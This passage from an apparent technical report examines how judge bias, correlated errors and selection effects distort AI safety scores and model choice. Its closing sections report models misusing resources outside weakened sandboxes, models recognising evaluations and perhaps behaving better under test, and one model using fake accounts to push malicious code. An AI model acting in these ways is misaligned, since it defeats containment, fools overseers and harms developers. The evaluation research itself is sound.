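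Under a stricter policy, each verdict that a judge wrongly leaves unchanged is an unsafe case it misses. If 15% of verdicts should change from safe to unsafe and only 5% do, the measured unsafe rate is 10 points too low. All five runs would have this error, so the spread between them would not reveal it. The error is also only partly shared between systems, because a system that often touches on sensitive subjects without doing obvious harm benefits more when the judge still applies the old policy.

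Choi and colleagues tested whether judge errors could change their ranking of models. In 1,000 simulations, they randomly flipped verdicts at rates based on the judge's disagreements with humans. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975, depending on the assumed error rates. But the ten leading models' harm rates ranged from 2.8% to 98.8%, so random flips were unlikely to reorder most of them.

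Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations, which use random flips, don't rule out systematic bias. GPT-5.4 had a harm rate of 47.1% and Gemini 3 Flash had 50.0%. The main judge, GPT-5.2, comes from the same company as GPT-5.4. If it understated GPT-5.4's harm rate by three points and graded Gemini correctly, Gemini would actually be safer.

### Models that fail alike

Correlated behaviour is different from correlated score error. Suppose systems A and B always do harm on the same tasks. Splitting traffic between them then gives no protection in a week with many such tasks, but an accurate grader would still score both correctly. If A instead fails only on medical questions and B only on legal ones, and the grader misses half the harm from each, both scores will understate the harm even though the systems fail on different tasks.

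Correlated behaviour does cause correlated sampling error if both systems take the same test. With n tasks and an accurate grader, the covariance of the two errors is

(h_AB − h_A·h_B)/n

where h_A and h_B are the harm rates and h_AB is the share of tasks on which both systems do harm. Suppose the harm rates are 3% and 4%, both systems fail on 2% of tasks, and the test has 1,000 tasks. The correlation between the errors is then 0.56. The standard error of the gap between the scores is 0.55 points, compared with 0.82 if each system had taken its own test. An evaluator can estimate this covariance directly, using only the task-by-task results.

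Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied similarity of behaviour on a larger scale. They gave 192 language models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and analysed the answers with item response theory, which examiners use for tests such as the GRE. In its standard form, the probability that a model passes a question is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

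where θ is the model's level on some underlying trait, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3.

Three traits explained 77% of the variation between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, names they chose by inspecting the questions. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another test of whether models refuse harmful requests, ranked the models similarly. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound harmful, correlated negatively with both.

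This makes an average safety score hard to interpret. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones averages 77.5%, and so does a model that refuses 75% and answers 80%. Adding a third benchmark that resembles the first would put the stricter model ahead without adding much information.

The 77% describes differences in recorded behaviour, so we can't use it to fill in a covariance matrix of score errors. If a judge favoured one model's style on every benchmark, the model's estimated traits would include that advantage. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate each trait to within about 5% of a standard deviation with 75 well-chosen questions in total, less than 2% of the full set, but the shorter test reproduces any consistent bias in the full one.

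Similar behaviour between models can also cause judge error when the judge is a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

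Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and a right answer as wrong if it got the question wrong itself. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model being scored is right on 60%, both are wrong on 15%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. Both are then right on 55% of questions, so the judge marks 55% + 9% = 64% of the model's answers as correct, four percentage points too many. If the two gave the same wrong answer on only a third of their joint mistakes, the score would be exactly right.

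The same judge underestimates the accuracy of a stronger model. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions, and both it and the judge are wrong on 8%. If they again give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the model's measured accuracy is 78% + 4.8% = 82.8%. The measured gap between the two models is then about 19 points, although the true gap is 30. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones.

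These questions had known answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety. But the mechanism is relevant if a judge overlooks the kinds of harm it would produce itself.

### Correlation depends on the score

Even when every answer is recorded, evaluators can calculate the wrong correlation. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies developers who privately test several variants of a model and submit the best. It cites Meta's testing of 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the winner's score, but by less if the variants' errors are highly correlated.

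Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.90 over all the questions together, but only 0.46 on the simple average of benchmark scores, which the leaderboard uses to rank models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Correlation between variants | Share of all questions | Share of the ranked score's variance |
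|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.94 | 91% | 9% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.40 | 9% | 91% |

The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, but the smaller one has much more sampling error, so most of the variance comes from it. Weighting the two correlations by the fourth column gives about 0.89, and weighting them by the fifth gives about 0.45, close to the reported figures. A safety score that averages a large benchmark with a small one will also get most of its variance from the small one.

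The correlation also depends on whether we treat the test as a sample of questions or of subjects. MMLU has 14,042 questions across 57 subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of individual questions, the correlation on the ranked score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. This makes sense because a model that struggles with one question in a subject is likely to struggle with others. Treating MMLU as a sample of 57 subjects makes its score less certain and gives its high correlation a larger effect on the ranked score's correlation.

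Yang and Chen got correlations of 0.46 and 0.92 from the same models' answers to the same questions. In the earlier example with three AI systems, an even split between B and C met the acceptance threshold only if the correlation of their errors was below about 0.76, so the split would be acceptable at 0.46 but not at 0.92.

They also audited 394 claims on a public leaderboard that one model beats the model from another developer just below it. In 391 cases, the gap was too small for an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, even before any correction for private variants. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. (This was a leaderboard of general ability. Safety scores can be much further apart, as the range in Choi and colleagues' test shows.)

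The claim for the top-ranked model was one of the three that passed, with a gap of 2.61 standard errors. If its developer had secretly tried 27 variants, the claim would hold only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimates. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the losing variants' scores are private. Yang and Chen therefore report the largest number of hidden variants at which each claim would still hold, for each assumed correlation, and do not estimate the true number.

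### How much leaderboards overstate their winners

Public leaderboards have an optimizer's curse even without hidden variants. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of tasks, re-ranked all the models, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled the result down to account for the full test's larger number of tasks. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the procedure accounts for correlation between models that take the same test.

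The top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. In 2025 a new model took the lead 13 times, and seven of those gains were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Among the 173 models, the data could not determine the order of a leading group of 13.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Both halves used the same grader, so this check, like the correction, covers only luck in the choice of tasks.

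Developers create a further selection effect when they use benchmark questions to tune a system's instructions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose freezing the shortlist of candidates after tuning and moving to fresh questions. They split these questions many times, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In tests on knowledge questions, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned system was better than the default. The relevant score for an AI buyer is that of the whole tuning and deployment procedure, because the buyer will use whichever candidate the procedure picks.

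### Which parts of the error covariance can be estimated

Suppose several judges grade the same systems. The error in judge j's score for system i has four parts:

mᵢⱼ − hᵢ = cᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here cᵢ is the average error that the judges make on system i, bⱼ is judge j's general harshness compared with the other judges, gᵢⱼ is judge j's particular bias against system i, and eᵢⱼ is random error. A negative bⱼ means leniency, and a negative gᵢⱼ means favouritism. The table shows what evaluators need in order to estimate each part.

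| Part of the error | Data that can estimate it | What those data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the choice of tasks | Task-by-task results for all the systems on the same test | Whether the test resembles the buyer's work |
| Chance in answers and verdicts | Repeated runs | Anything that stays the same in every run |
| Differences between judges (b and g) | Several judges on the same answers | Mistakes that all the judges make |
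| Mistakes that all the judges make (c) | Human labels on a random sample of each system's answers | Mistakes that the humans make |

The scores alone can't separate c from the true harm rate. Suppose three judges give A harm rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, and give B 3%, 4% and 5%, so the averages are 3% and 4%. The judges differ in harshness, but each rates B one percentage point higher than A, so comparing them reveals no bias towards either system. If on average they miss half the harm from both systems, the true rates are 6% and 8%, and A is safer. If on average they miss half of A's harm and none of B's, the true rates are 6% and 4%, and B is safer.

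Even the parts that judges can reveal are hard to estimate with only a few judges. Six judges, as in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, give six pairs of errors for any two systems. If the estimated correlation between those errors is 0.9 and the errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99. That is too wide for the buyer to decide whether the split between B and C is acceptable. The buyer would need about 20 judges to be confident that the correlation is above 0.76.

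This calculation assumes that each judge is an independent draw, but Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it. If the judges come from a few companies or have similar training, 20 of them provide less information than 20 independent ones. Testing more tasks doesn't help, because it reduces only e.

A buyer can estimate c for each system by having people label a random sample of its answers, as in the audits described earlier. The entries for c then depend on whose labels are treated as correct, and two native speakers given the same instructions agreed with a kappa of only 0.586.

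## Experiments in choosing among language models

Researchers can use recorded benchmark answers to test ways of choosing models. The records hold every model's score and cost on every question, so researchers can choose models using part of the data and check the choice on the rest. This partly makes up for the lack of a market record. But most of these experiments treat the recorded scores as correct, and most are about quality or cost, not safety.

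### One model for each kind of work

Khosravi and Huo's problem, picking one model for each kind of work within a fixed budget, is the closest to the AI buyer's. Call each kind of work a workload, and let wⱼ be workload j's share of all requests and μ(k, j) the average quality of model k on it. The company chooses a model x(j) for each workload to maximise

the sum over workloads of wⱼ·μ(x(j), j)

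The workload shares are fixed, so the company can't hedge by adjusting them as an investor adjusts portfolio weights.

The uncertain input is the table of qualities. The uncertainty set is a box in which each entry can lie up to ηⱼ/2 above or below its estimate. The width ηⱼ is the largest possible difference between the grader's errors on any two models for workload j.

Suppose coding and customer support each make up half the work, and the budget covers the large model for only one of them.

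| Estimated quality | Coding | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Small model | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The best affordable choice is to use the large model for coding and the small one for support, which gives an average quality of 0.825. The reverse gives 0.775, and the small model for everything gives 0.725.

If the grader scored both models 0.2 too high on coding, the true average of every option is 0.1 lower, so the choice doesn't change. This is the half of Khosravi and Huo's lemma that covers harmless errors. Every option uses exactly one model for coding, so an error common to all models on that workload changes every total equally, while an error specific to one model affects only the options that use it. If the grader scored the large model 0.25 too high on both workloads, the chosen option's true average is 0.70, and the company should have used the small model for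 both.

Large errors of this kind occur. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first graded answers with a program that looked for the first letter of the reply. This program mis-scored one wordy model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 percentage points, against an average of 5 across all the models.

### The two-solve test

The box contains infinitely many tables, but the company needs to solve the problem for only two of them. It first uses the estimated scores. It then lowers every score the first answer relies on by ηⱼ/2, raises all the others by ηⱼ/2, and solves the problem again. If the first answer is still optimal, it is optimal for every table in the box, and Khosravi and Huo call it settled.

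One adverse table is enough because the first answer and a rival differ only on workloads where they use different models. The rival looks best when the first answer's scores there are as low as possible and its own are as high as possible. The adverse table does this for every rival at once. The first answer is therefore settled exactly when, for every affordable rival,

estimated lead ≥ the sum of wⱼηⱼ over the workloads where the two differ

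In the example, the first answer leads its reverse by 0.05, and the two differ on both workloads, so the choice is settled if η is at most 0.05. With η = 0.04, the first answer averages 0.805 on the adverse table and its reverse averages 0.795. With η = 0.08, the averages are 0.785 and 0.815, so the test fails.

The second solve also gives the first answer's maximum regret, which is 0.03 in the failed case. The test checks only whether this regret is zero. A company that could accept a small regret might keep its first answer even when the test fails.

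### How much error the choices could withstand

Khosravi and Huo applied the test to two collections of recorded model scores and prices, LLMRouterBench and RouterBench. For each collection, they made 30 random splits of the data and tried seven budgets, which gives 210 cases. In each case, they widened the box until the first answer stopped being optimal. The table shows four of the budgets.

| Budget, as a multiple of the cheapest possible | Median tolerable width, LLMRouterBench | Splits (of 30) that tolerate 0.02, LLMRouterBench | Median tolerable width, RouterBench |
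|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.0456 | 21 | 0.0132 |
| 2 | 0.0179 | 14 | 0.0133 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0 | 0.0037 |
| 12 | 0.0045 | 3 | 0.0101 |

On LLMRouterBench, a tight budget rules out many expensive rivals, so fewer errors can change the choice. RouterBench has no such clear pattern.

Khosravi and Huo then measured how wide the box should be and got a median of 0.128. At that width, only 1 of the 210 LLMRouterBench cases was settled.

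The 0.128 comes from a video app, not from language models. Khosravi and Huo treated clicks as the recorded score and likes as the outcome the company cares about. Likes were 36 times rarer than clicks, so most of the 0.128 is variation in click rates. They also tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of paired answers from 48 models on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Its errors had a larger median width, 0.336. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice in about a third of cases, but averaging over both orders only reduced the width to 0.330.

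These widths measure the gap between the most overrated and the most underrated model. That gap will usually be larger among 48 models than on a shortlist of three. At a width of 0.02, the test settled 65 of the 210 cases, so it could be useful to a buyer with a shortlist and a grader that treats the models almost equally.

A model's score errors can be linked across workloads. Khosravi and Huo repeated the analysis with a smaller set of possible errors, in which each model has the same error on all its work. In the two-model example, this raises the tolerable width from 0.05 to 0.20, because an error in the large model's scores affects both options that use it by the same amount. In their data, the tolerable width rose by about a third on average. At a width of 0.128, the number of settled cases across the two collections rose from one to two out of 420.

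### What better measurement was worth

Khosravi and Huo also solved the problem exactly with three quality tables, at eight times the cheapest budget. The first table came from simulated company records, in which some models had received easier requests than others. The second corrected for that with random re-tests, and the third used the true outcomes. The resulting choices had true average qualities of 0.480, 0.492 and 0.526. Because the solutions were already exact, a better optimiser could not have improved any of these results without better data.

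Some of the improvement came from spending more. The three choices cost $3,109, $3,850 and $4,386 per million requests, all under the same cap of $4,557. With poor information, the company sent work to cheap models when it could have afforded better ones.

A second comparison used 150 paid tasks from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work. The cost of a choice was the price of the models' attempts plus the payout for each task they failed. The best single model cost $71,625. Choosing a model for each payout band from observed success rates cost $70,625, and choosing for each task with the outcome already known cost $35,625. The $35,000 difference between the last two is the most that better information could save, since nobody knows each outcome in advance.

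Correcting only one source of error can make the choice worse. In the video data, a company that trusted its records lost 1.76 likes per thousand requests compared with the best choice. Removing the bias in who saw what, but still scoring by clicks, raised the loss to 2.01 because the two biases had partly cancelled. Khosravi and Huo's method, which makes a rougher correction, lost 1.57.

### Margins on an acceptance test

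In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested acceptance thresholds directly. A router sends each request to one of several models or declines to answer. The operator sets a maximum average loss for answered requests and a minimum share of requests to answer. For 19 families of tasks, Hu and colleagues built routers on 20% of the RouterBench data, audited them on another 20%, and checked the chosen router on the remaining 60%.

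| Rule for choosing a router | Cases in which it deployed one (%) | Deployments that broke a threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes the audit | 91.8 | 32.2 |
| Pass with a margin of 0.05 | 87.7 | 7.3 |
| Pass with a margin of 0.10 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Pass with a margin of 0.15 | 82.7 | 0.4 |
| Bootstrap bounds pass with a margin of 0.05 | 85.8 | 0.7 |
| Formal test that allows for the number of routers | 78.4 | 0.1 |

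The cheapest router that passes tends to be close to a threshold, and its audit result is often too favourable. Choosing the router on separate data before the audit still left 21.1% of deployments in breach. The average breach under the cheapest-router rule was 3.15 percentage points, so not all breaches were small.

For a single pick, a norm ball is equivalent to a fixed margin. The bootstrap bounds are more like an ellipsoid because they are wider for routers with less reliable results. Combined with a margin of 0.05, they broke the thresholds less often than a fixed margin of 0.10, with almost as many deployments. But a fixed margin of 0.15 broke them even less often, so the more elaborate rule has no clear overall advantage.

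The margins produced only part of the improvement. The fixed-margin and bootstrap rules also considered every qualifying router within 25% of the lowest cost and picked one with more room to spare. With a margin of zero, this alone reduced the failure rate from 32.2% to 24.4%. The cautious rules also picked more expensive routers.

This is the clearest evidence that caution can improve a choice among AI systems. However, Hu and colleagues used loss ceilings of 30%, 50% and 70%, which leave room for a margin of 10 points. A buyer with a harm threshold of 4% who applied the same margin would reject every system. The audit and the final check also used the same scoring, so a lenient grader would have made the routers look better in both.

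### Routing on a lower bound

Markovic-Voronov, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models*, protect a router against errors in its estimator, which predicts how well each model will answer each request. The robust version puts an interval around every prediction and uses the lower end, just as a box uncertainty set in a portfolio problem subtracts a margin from each estimated return. They refitted the estimator on 100 random resamples of its training data and used the 10th percentile of the 100 predictions as the lower end.

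The baseline was the same estimator without the lower bound. The last column gives the share of requests for which the two versions picked models with equally wide intervals, usually because they picked the same model.

| Data and estimator | Effect of the lower bound | Equal intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models, decision trees (XGBoost) | Better; the best method tested | 34.7 |
| 20 models, 5 nearest neighbours | Clearly better | 77.1 |
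| 20 models, 40 nearest neighbours | About the same | 83.7 |
| 11 models, decision trees (XGBoost) | No significant difference | 98.2 |
| 11 models, 5 nearest neighbours | Up to 1.7% better | 36.9 |
| 11 models, 40 nearest neighbours | Up to 14.4% better | 44.6 |

With decision trees on the second dataset, the lower bound rarely changed the pick, so it could not have improved the results much. The 14.4% gain came from improving a weak estimator, and plain decision trees still did better than the improved version. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also report gains of up to 24%, but those came from planning whole batches of requests together.

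Percentiles from the 5th to the 30th gave similar results, so the exact amount of caution seems to matter little. Part of the gain may come from combining many refits, which often improves a noisy estimator, rather than from using a low percentile. A comparison with a single fit can't separate the two effects.

The intervals cover only the noise from a limited training sample. If the grader favoured one model throughout the training data, all 100 refits would favour it too.

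### Asking several models

A router can also hedge by consulting several models on the same question. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, turn a router's scores into a set of models whose answers they then combine by voting. They want the set to contain at least one model that answers correctly. On n calibration questions with known answers, they make the sets just large enough that

(questions whose set has no correct model + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

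With 999 questions and α = 10%, up to 99 sets can fail. On new questions of the same kind, the chance of a failure is then at most α. (If no model can answer, the method should abstain, and failing to do so counts as a failure.)

The experiments tested RACER with seven small open-weight models and three existing routers. Adding RACER to the routers raised their average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.2, 1.4 and 3.6 points. The best version reached 62.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best single model. RACER used up to 58.6% fewer model calls than querying all seven models.

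These baselines are fairly weak. The router with the 3.6-point gain had the same accuracy as one of the seven models on every benchmark, so it probably sent every question to that model. Picking the best model for each benchmark in hindsight would also have averaged 62.1%, with one call per question. A company that knows which model is best for each workload may therefore gain little from RACER.

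The guarantee is less useful for safety. If a set contains one safe model and two unsafe ones, the vote can still produce a harmful answer. The guarantee also depends on accurate calibration labels. If the grader marks an answer correct when none is on 4% of questions, a measured failure rate of 10% could really be 14%.

Consulting several models can't help when they all fail on the same question. If this happens on a share β of questions, no router or vote that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%.

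Correlations between pairs of models can't determine β. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and any two fail independently of each other. If the number of models that fail is always odd, all three fail together on 25% of questions. If it is always even, all three never fail together. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so an equal split among the models has the same variance, although the worst outcomes are very different. Similarly, pairwise correlations between judges don't determine how often they all miss the same harm.

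Chen also tested learned routers on 15 mostly newer and stronger models. The best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and perfect routing would have reached 96.7%. One router achieved about 9% of that possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero, and three more sophisticated ones achieved none of it. RACER's gains with small, specialised models may therefore not carry over to the strongest ones.

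### Different models for different users

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, use "portfolio" to mean a short list of options without weights. They wanted to protect users whose preferences differ from the average. They used about 89,000 decisive votes from Arena (formerly LMArena) on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted 389 rankings, mostly to votes in particular languages or on particular tasks. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a probability of winning at or above a chosen threshold.

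One of their methods adds, at each step, the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking at the same probability. A list of six models covered twice as many votes as the global top six. (For the models, they had to infer most preferences from the rankings, because each vote compares only two models.)

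Coverage overstates the practical benefit because a vote counts if any ranking on the list predicts it. A ranking with widely spaced scores and the same ranking upside down would together cover every vote without helping to predict any of them. A short list is useful only if the company can tell in advance which option suits a user. Language is a promising guide. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings for one language fitted votes in that language much better than the global ranking did, although they tested this on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings.

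Choosing models by language could also matter for safety, since Grok 4.20 did far worse on the Spanish prompts than on the American ones in Choi and colleagues' test. But a portfolio chosen this way protects against differences between users and not against errors in the scores. If a judge favoured one model in every language, that model's scores would be too high in all of them.

### Ranking models by their worst answers

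Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, do use safety scores. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three LLM judges assessed each answer for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. The four combined ratings run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more harm. Writing them as b, f, e and k, the any-harm score is

H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)

Four ratings of 0.5 give H = 0.94. The 95% CVaR of H was above 0.96 for ten of the 11 models, so it hardly distinguished them. The values crowd together because H cannot exceed 1, as also happens with yes-or-no harm. Abhishek and colleagues therefore rank models by the CVaR of the log-risk, −ln(1 − H), which spreads out values of H near 1. An H of 0.96 becomes 3.2, and 0.998 becomes 6.2. The table shows six of the models.

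| Model | Average log-risk | 95% CVaR of log-risk | 95% CVaR of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 0.984 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.74 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 0.998 |

Abhishek and colleagues propose accepting every model whose CVaR is below a chosen limit. They prefer CVaR to the average, arguing that models with similar averages can have very different tails. Yet the two measures rank the 11 models identically, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. A CVaR limit of 4 accepts the same five models as an average limit of 0.6, so in this test CVaR would rarely have changed a buyer's decision.

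The log scale also magnifies small errors at the top of the rating scale. A rating of 0.99 on one dimension adds 4.6 to an answer's log-risk, while a rating of 1 adds 13.8, which would be infinite without a small constant in the formula. The worst 5% contains about 45 answers, so changing one rating in that group from 0.99 to 1 raises the CVaR by about 0.2, compared with a gap of 0.28 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

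Abhishek and colleagues checked the ranking in two ways. Resampling the prompts separated 80% of the pairs of models, and the uncertain pairs were mostly neighbours in the ranking. Leaving out one judge at a time reversed at most three of the 55 pairs. But two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. Without human labels, neither check can detect mistakes that all three judges share. SHARP also has no uncertainty set, so although it accounts for bad tails that an average can hide, it doesn't protect the choice of model from errors in the ratings.

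### Safety scores with correlated errors

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that used robust optimisation to choose among AI systems from safety scores with correlated errors. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) notes that routing research usually aims for the best performance within a budget and rarely separates different kinds of uncertainty.

Two studies cover parts of the problem. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares the safety of candidate models when there are no correct labels, as when a Norwegian public agency wants to run a model locally. It checks whether score differences come mainly from the models rather than the judge, and whether they stay stable when the test is repeated. These checks help a buyer decide whether to trust a comparison, but the paper doesn't include a robust rule for choosing a model.

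*Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold when the judge makes mistakes. One of its experiments uses SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers. Correcting for the judge's estimated error rates beat relying on human labels alone only when the judge was fairly accurate. Knowing those error rates exactly always helped. The test accepts or rejects one model at a time, so correlation between different models' errors doesn't arise.

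A direct test would need several models, several judges, and enough human labels to estimate each model's true harm rate. Researchers could then use each rule to choose a model from the judges' scores, and use the human labels to measure the regret of each choice. Choi and colleagues' data have ten leading models and up to three judges, but only 700 human-labelled answers. If these were spread evenly, each model would have 70, and a harm rate near 50% would have a standard error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to tell the best models from the worst, but not to compare rules that disagree only about models with similar harm rates.

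## Release decisions made on uncertain safety evidence

AI developers already release models on evidence that contains these errors, and they mostly use judgement to allow for them. The main public record is the system card, a report on a new model's tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model. Some cards account for sampling error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". For errors that more testing can't remove, cards usually give only a caveat, with no estimate of the error's size.

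### Three sandbox scores

Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks the agent can reach. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Pogorelec (2026) covered the release in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

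It is unclear how many scenarios these percentages are based on, though Anthropic publishes such numbers for some tests. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card for an earlier model, gives about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions for the company's main behavioural audit. For weakened sandboxes, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks and puts something useful just outside the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that this test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox. The system card's figures may come from the same scenarios, but this is not confirmed.

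The table therefore gives the standard error of each gap, in percentage points, for several sample sizes. The smallest is 26, counting each sandbox as a single observation. The middle one assumes 1,700 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same sandbox.

| Independent scenarios per model | Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (gap 0.2) | Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 (gap 35.9) |
|---|---|---|
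| 26 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 230 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1,700 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The gap between the two newer models is well within sampling error in every row. With 1,700 scenarios, the gap is about three cases (53 against 56). Even if the models behaved identically in every other scenario, all three extra cases would fall on the same model by chance one time in four. An evaluator would need about 62,000 independent scenarios per model for a gap of 0.2 points to reach two standard errors.

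The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is more than three standard errors even with 26 observations. A grader with the same error rates for both models could not have created the gap either, because such a grader can only shrink a true gap. Something specific to one of the models would have to explain it.

The definition of misuse matters more than the sample size. In Siren, Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable basis for thinking this was allowed. 杨 reports that the newest models reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but made unjustified use of something there in only 0.6% to 1.6%. For Mythos 5, the rate of unjustified use was 25.8%. A buyer who tolerates a misuse rate of up to 4% would accept the newest models if misuse means unjustified use, but reject them all if it includes any attempt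 to reach outside.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test lowers its own measured harm rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed this or acted on it each time, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how much the harm rate is biased.

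Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test affects what its models do. Reviewers use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

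A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system does harm at rate h when it doesn't recognise a test, and recognition prevents the harm in a share a of the cases where it would otherwise occur. Then

measured rate = (1 − a)h

The next table applies this to the sandbox scores. The second row uses the awareness figures from the behavioural audit, a different test, so it is only an illustration.

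| Share of harm that recognition prevents | Mythos 5.2, rate without recognition | Opus 5.5, rate without recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 43% and 36% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 92% for both | 39% | 41% |
| 96% for both | 78% | 83% |

Under the second row's assumption, Opus 5.5 becomes the safer of the two, but both remain far safer than Mythos 5. Recognition could explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5 only if it prevented about 92% of the harm that Mythos 5.2 would otherwise do, and none of Mythos 5's. That seems unlikely given the 43% figure, but neither source rules it out.

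In an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model's safety score worse than its real behaviour would justify. When a scenario appears simulated, the model may take actions that it would avoid if real people appeared to be at risk. The uncertainty set therefore has to extend in both directions, unless the evaluator can show which effect is larger.

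An AI model can score higher on a safety test because it recognises the test. An investor's estimate of a share's expected return can also be wrong, but the share doesn't earn more while an analyst is measuring it. The closest parallel in markets is a very large investor whose trades move prices. The error from test recognition depends on the test, how the developer trains the model, and how the buyer uses the score.

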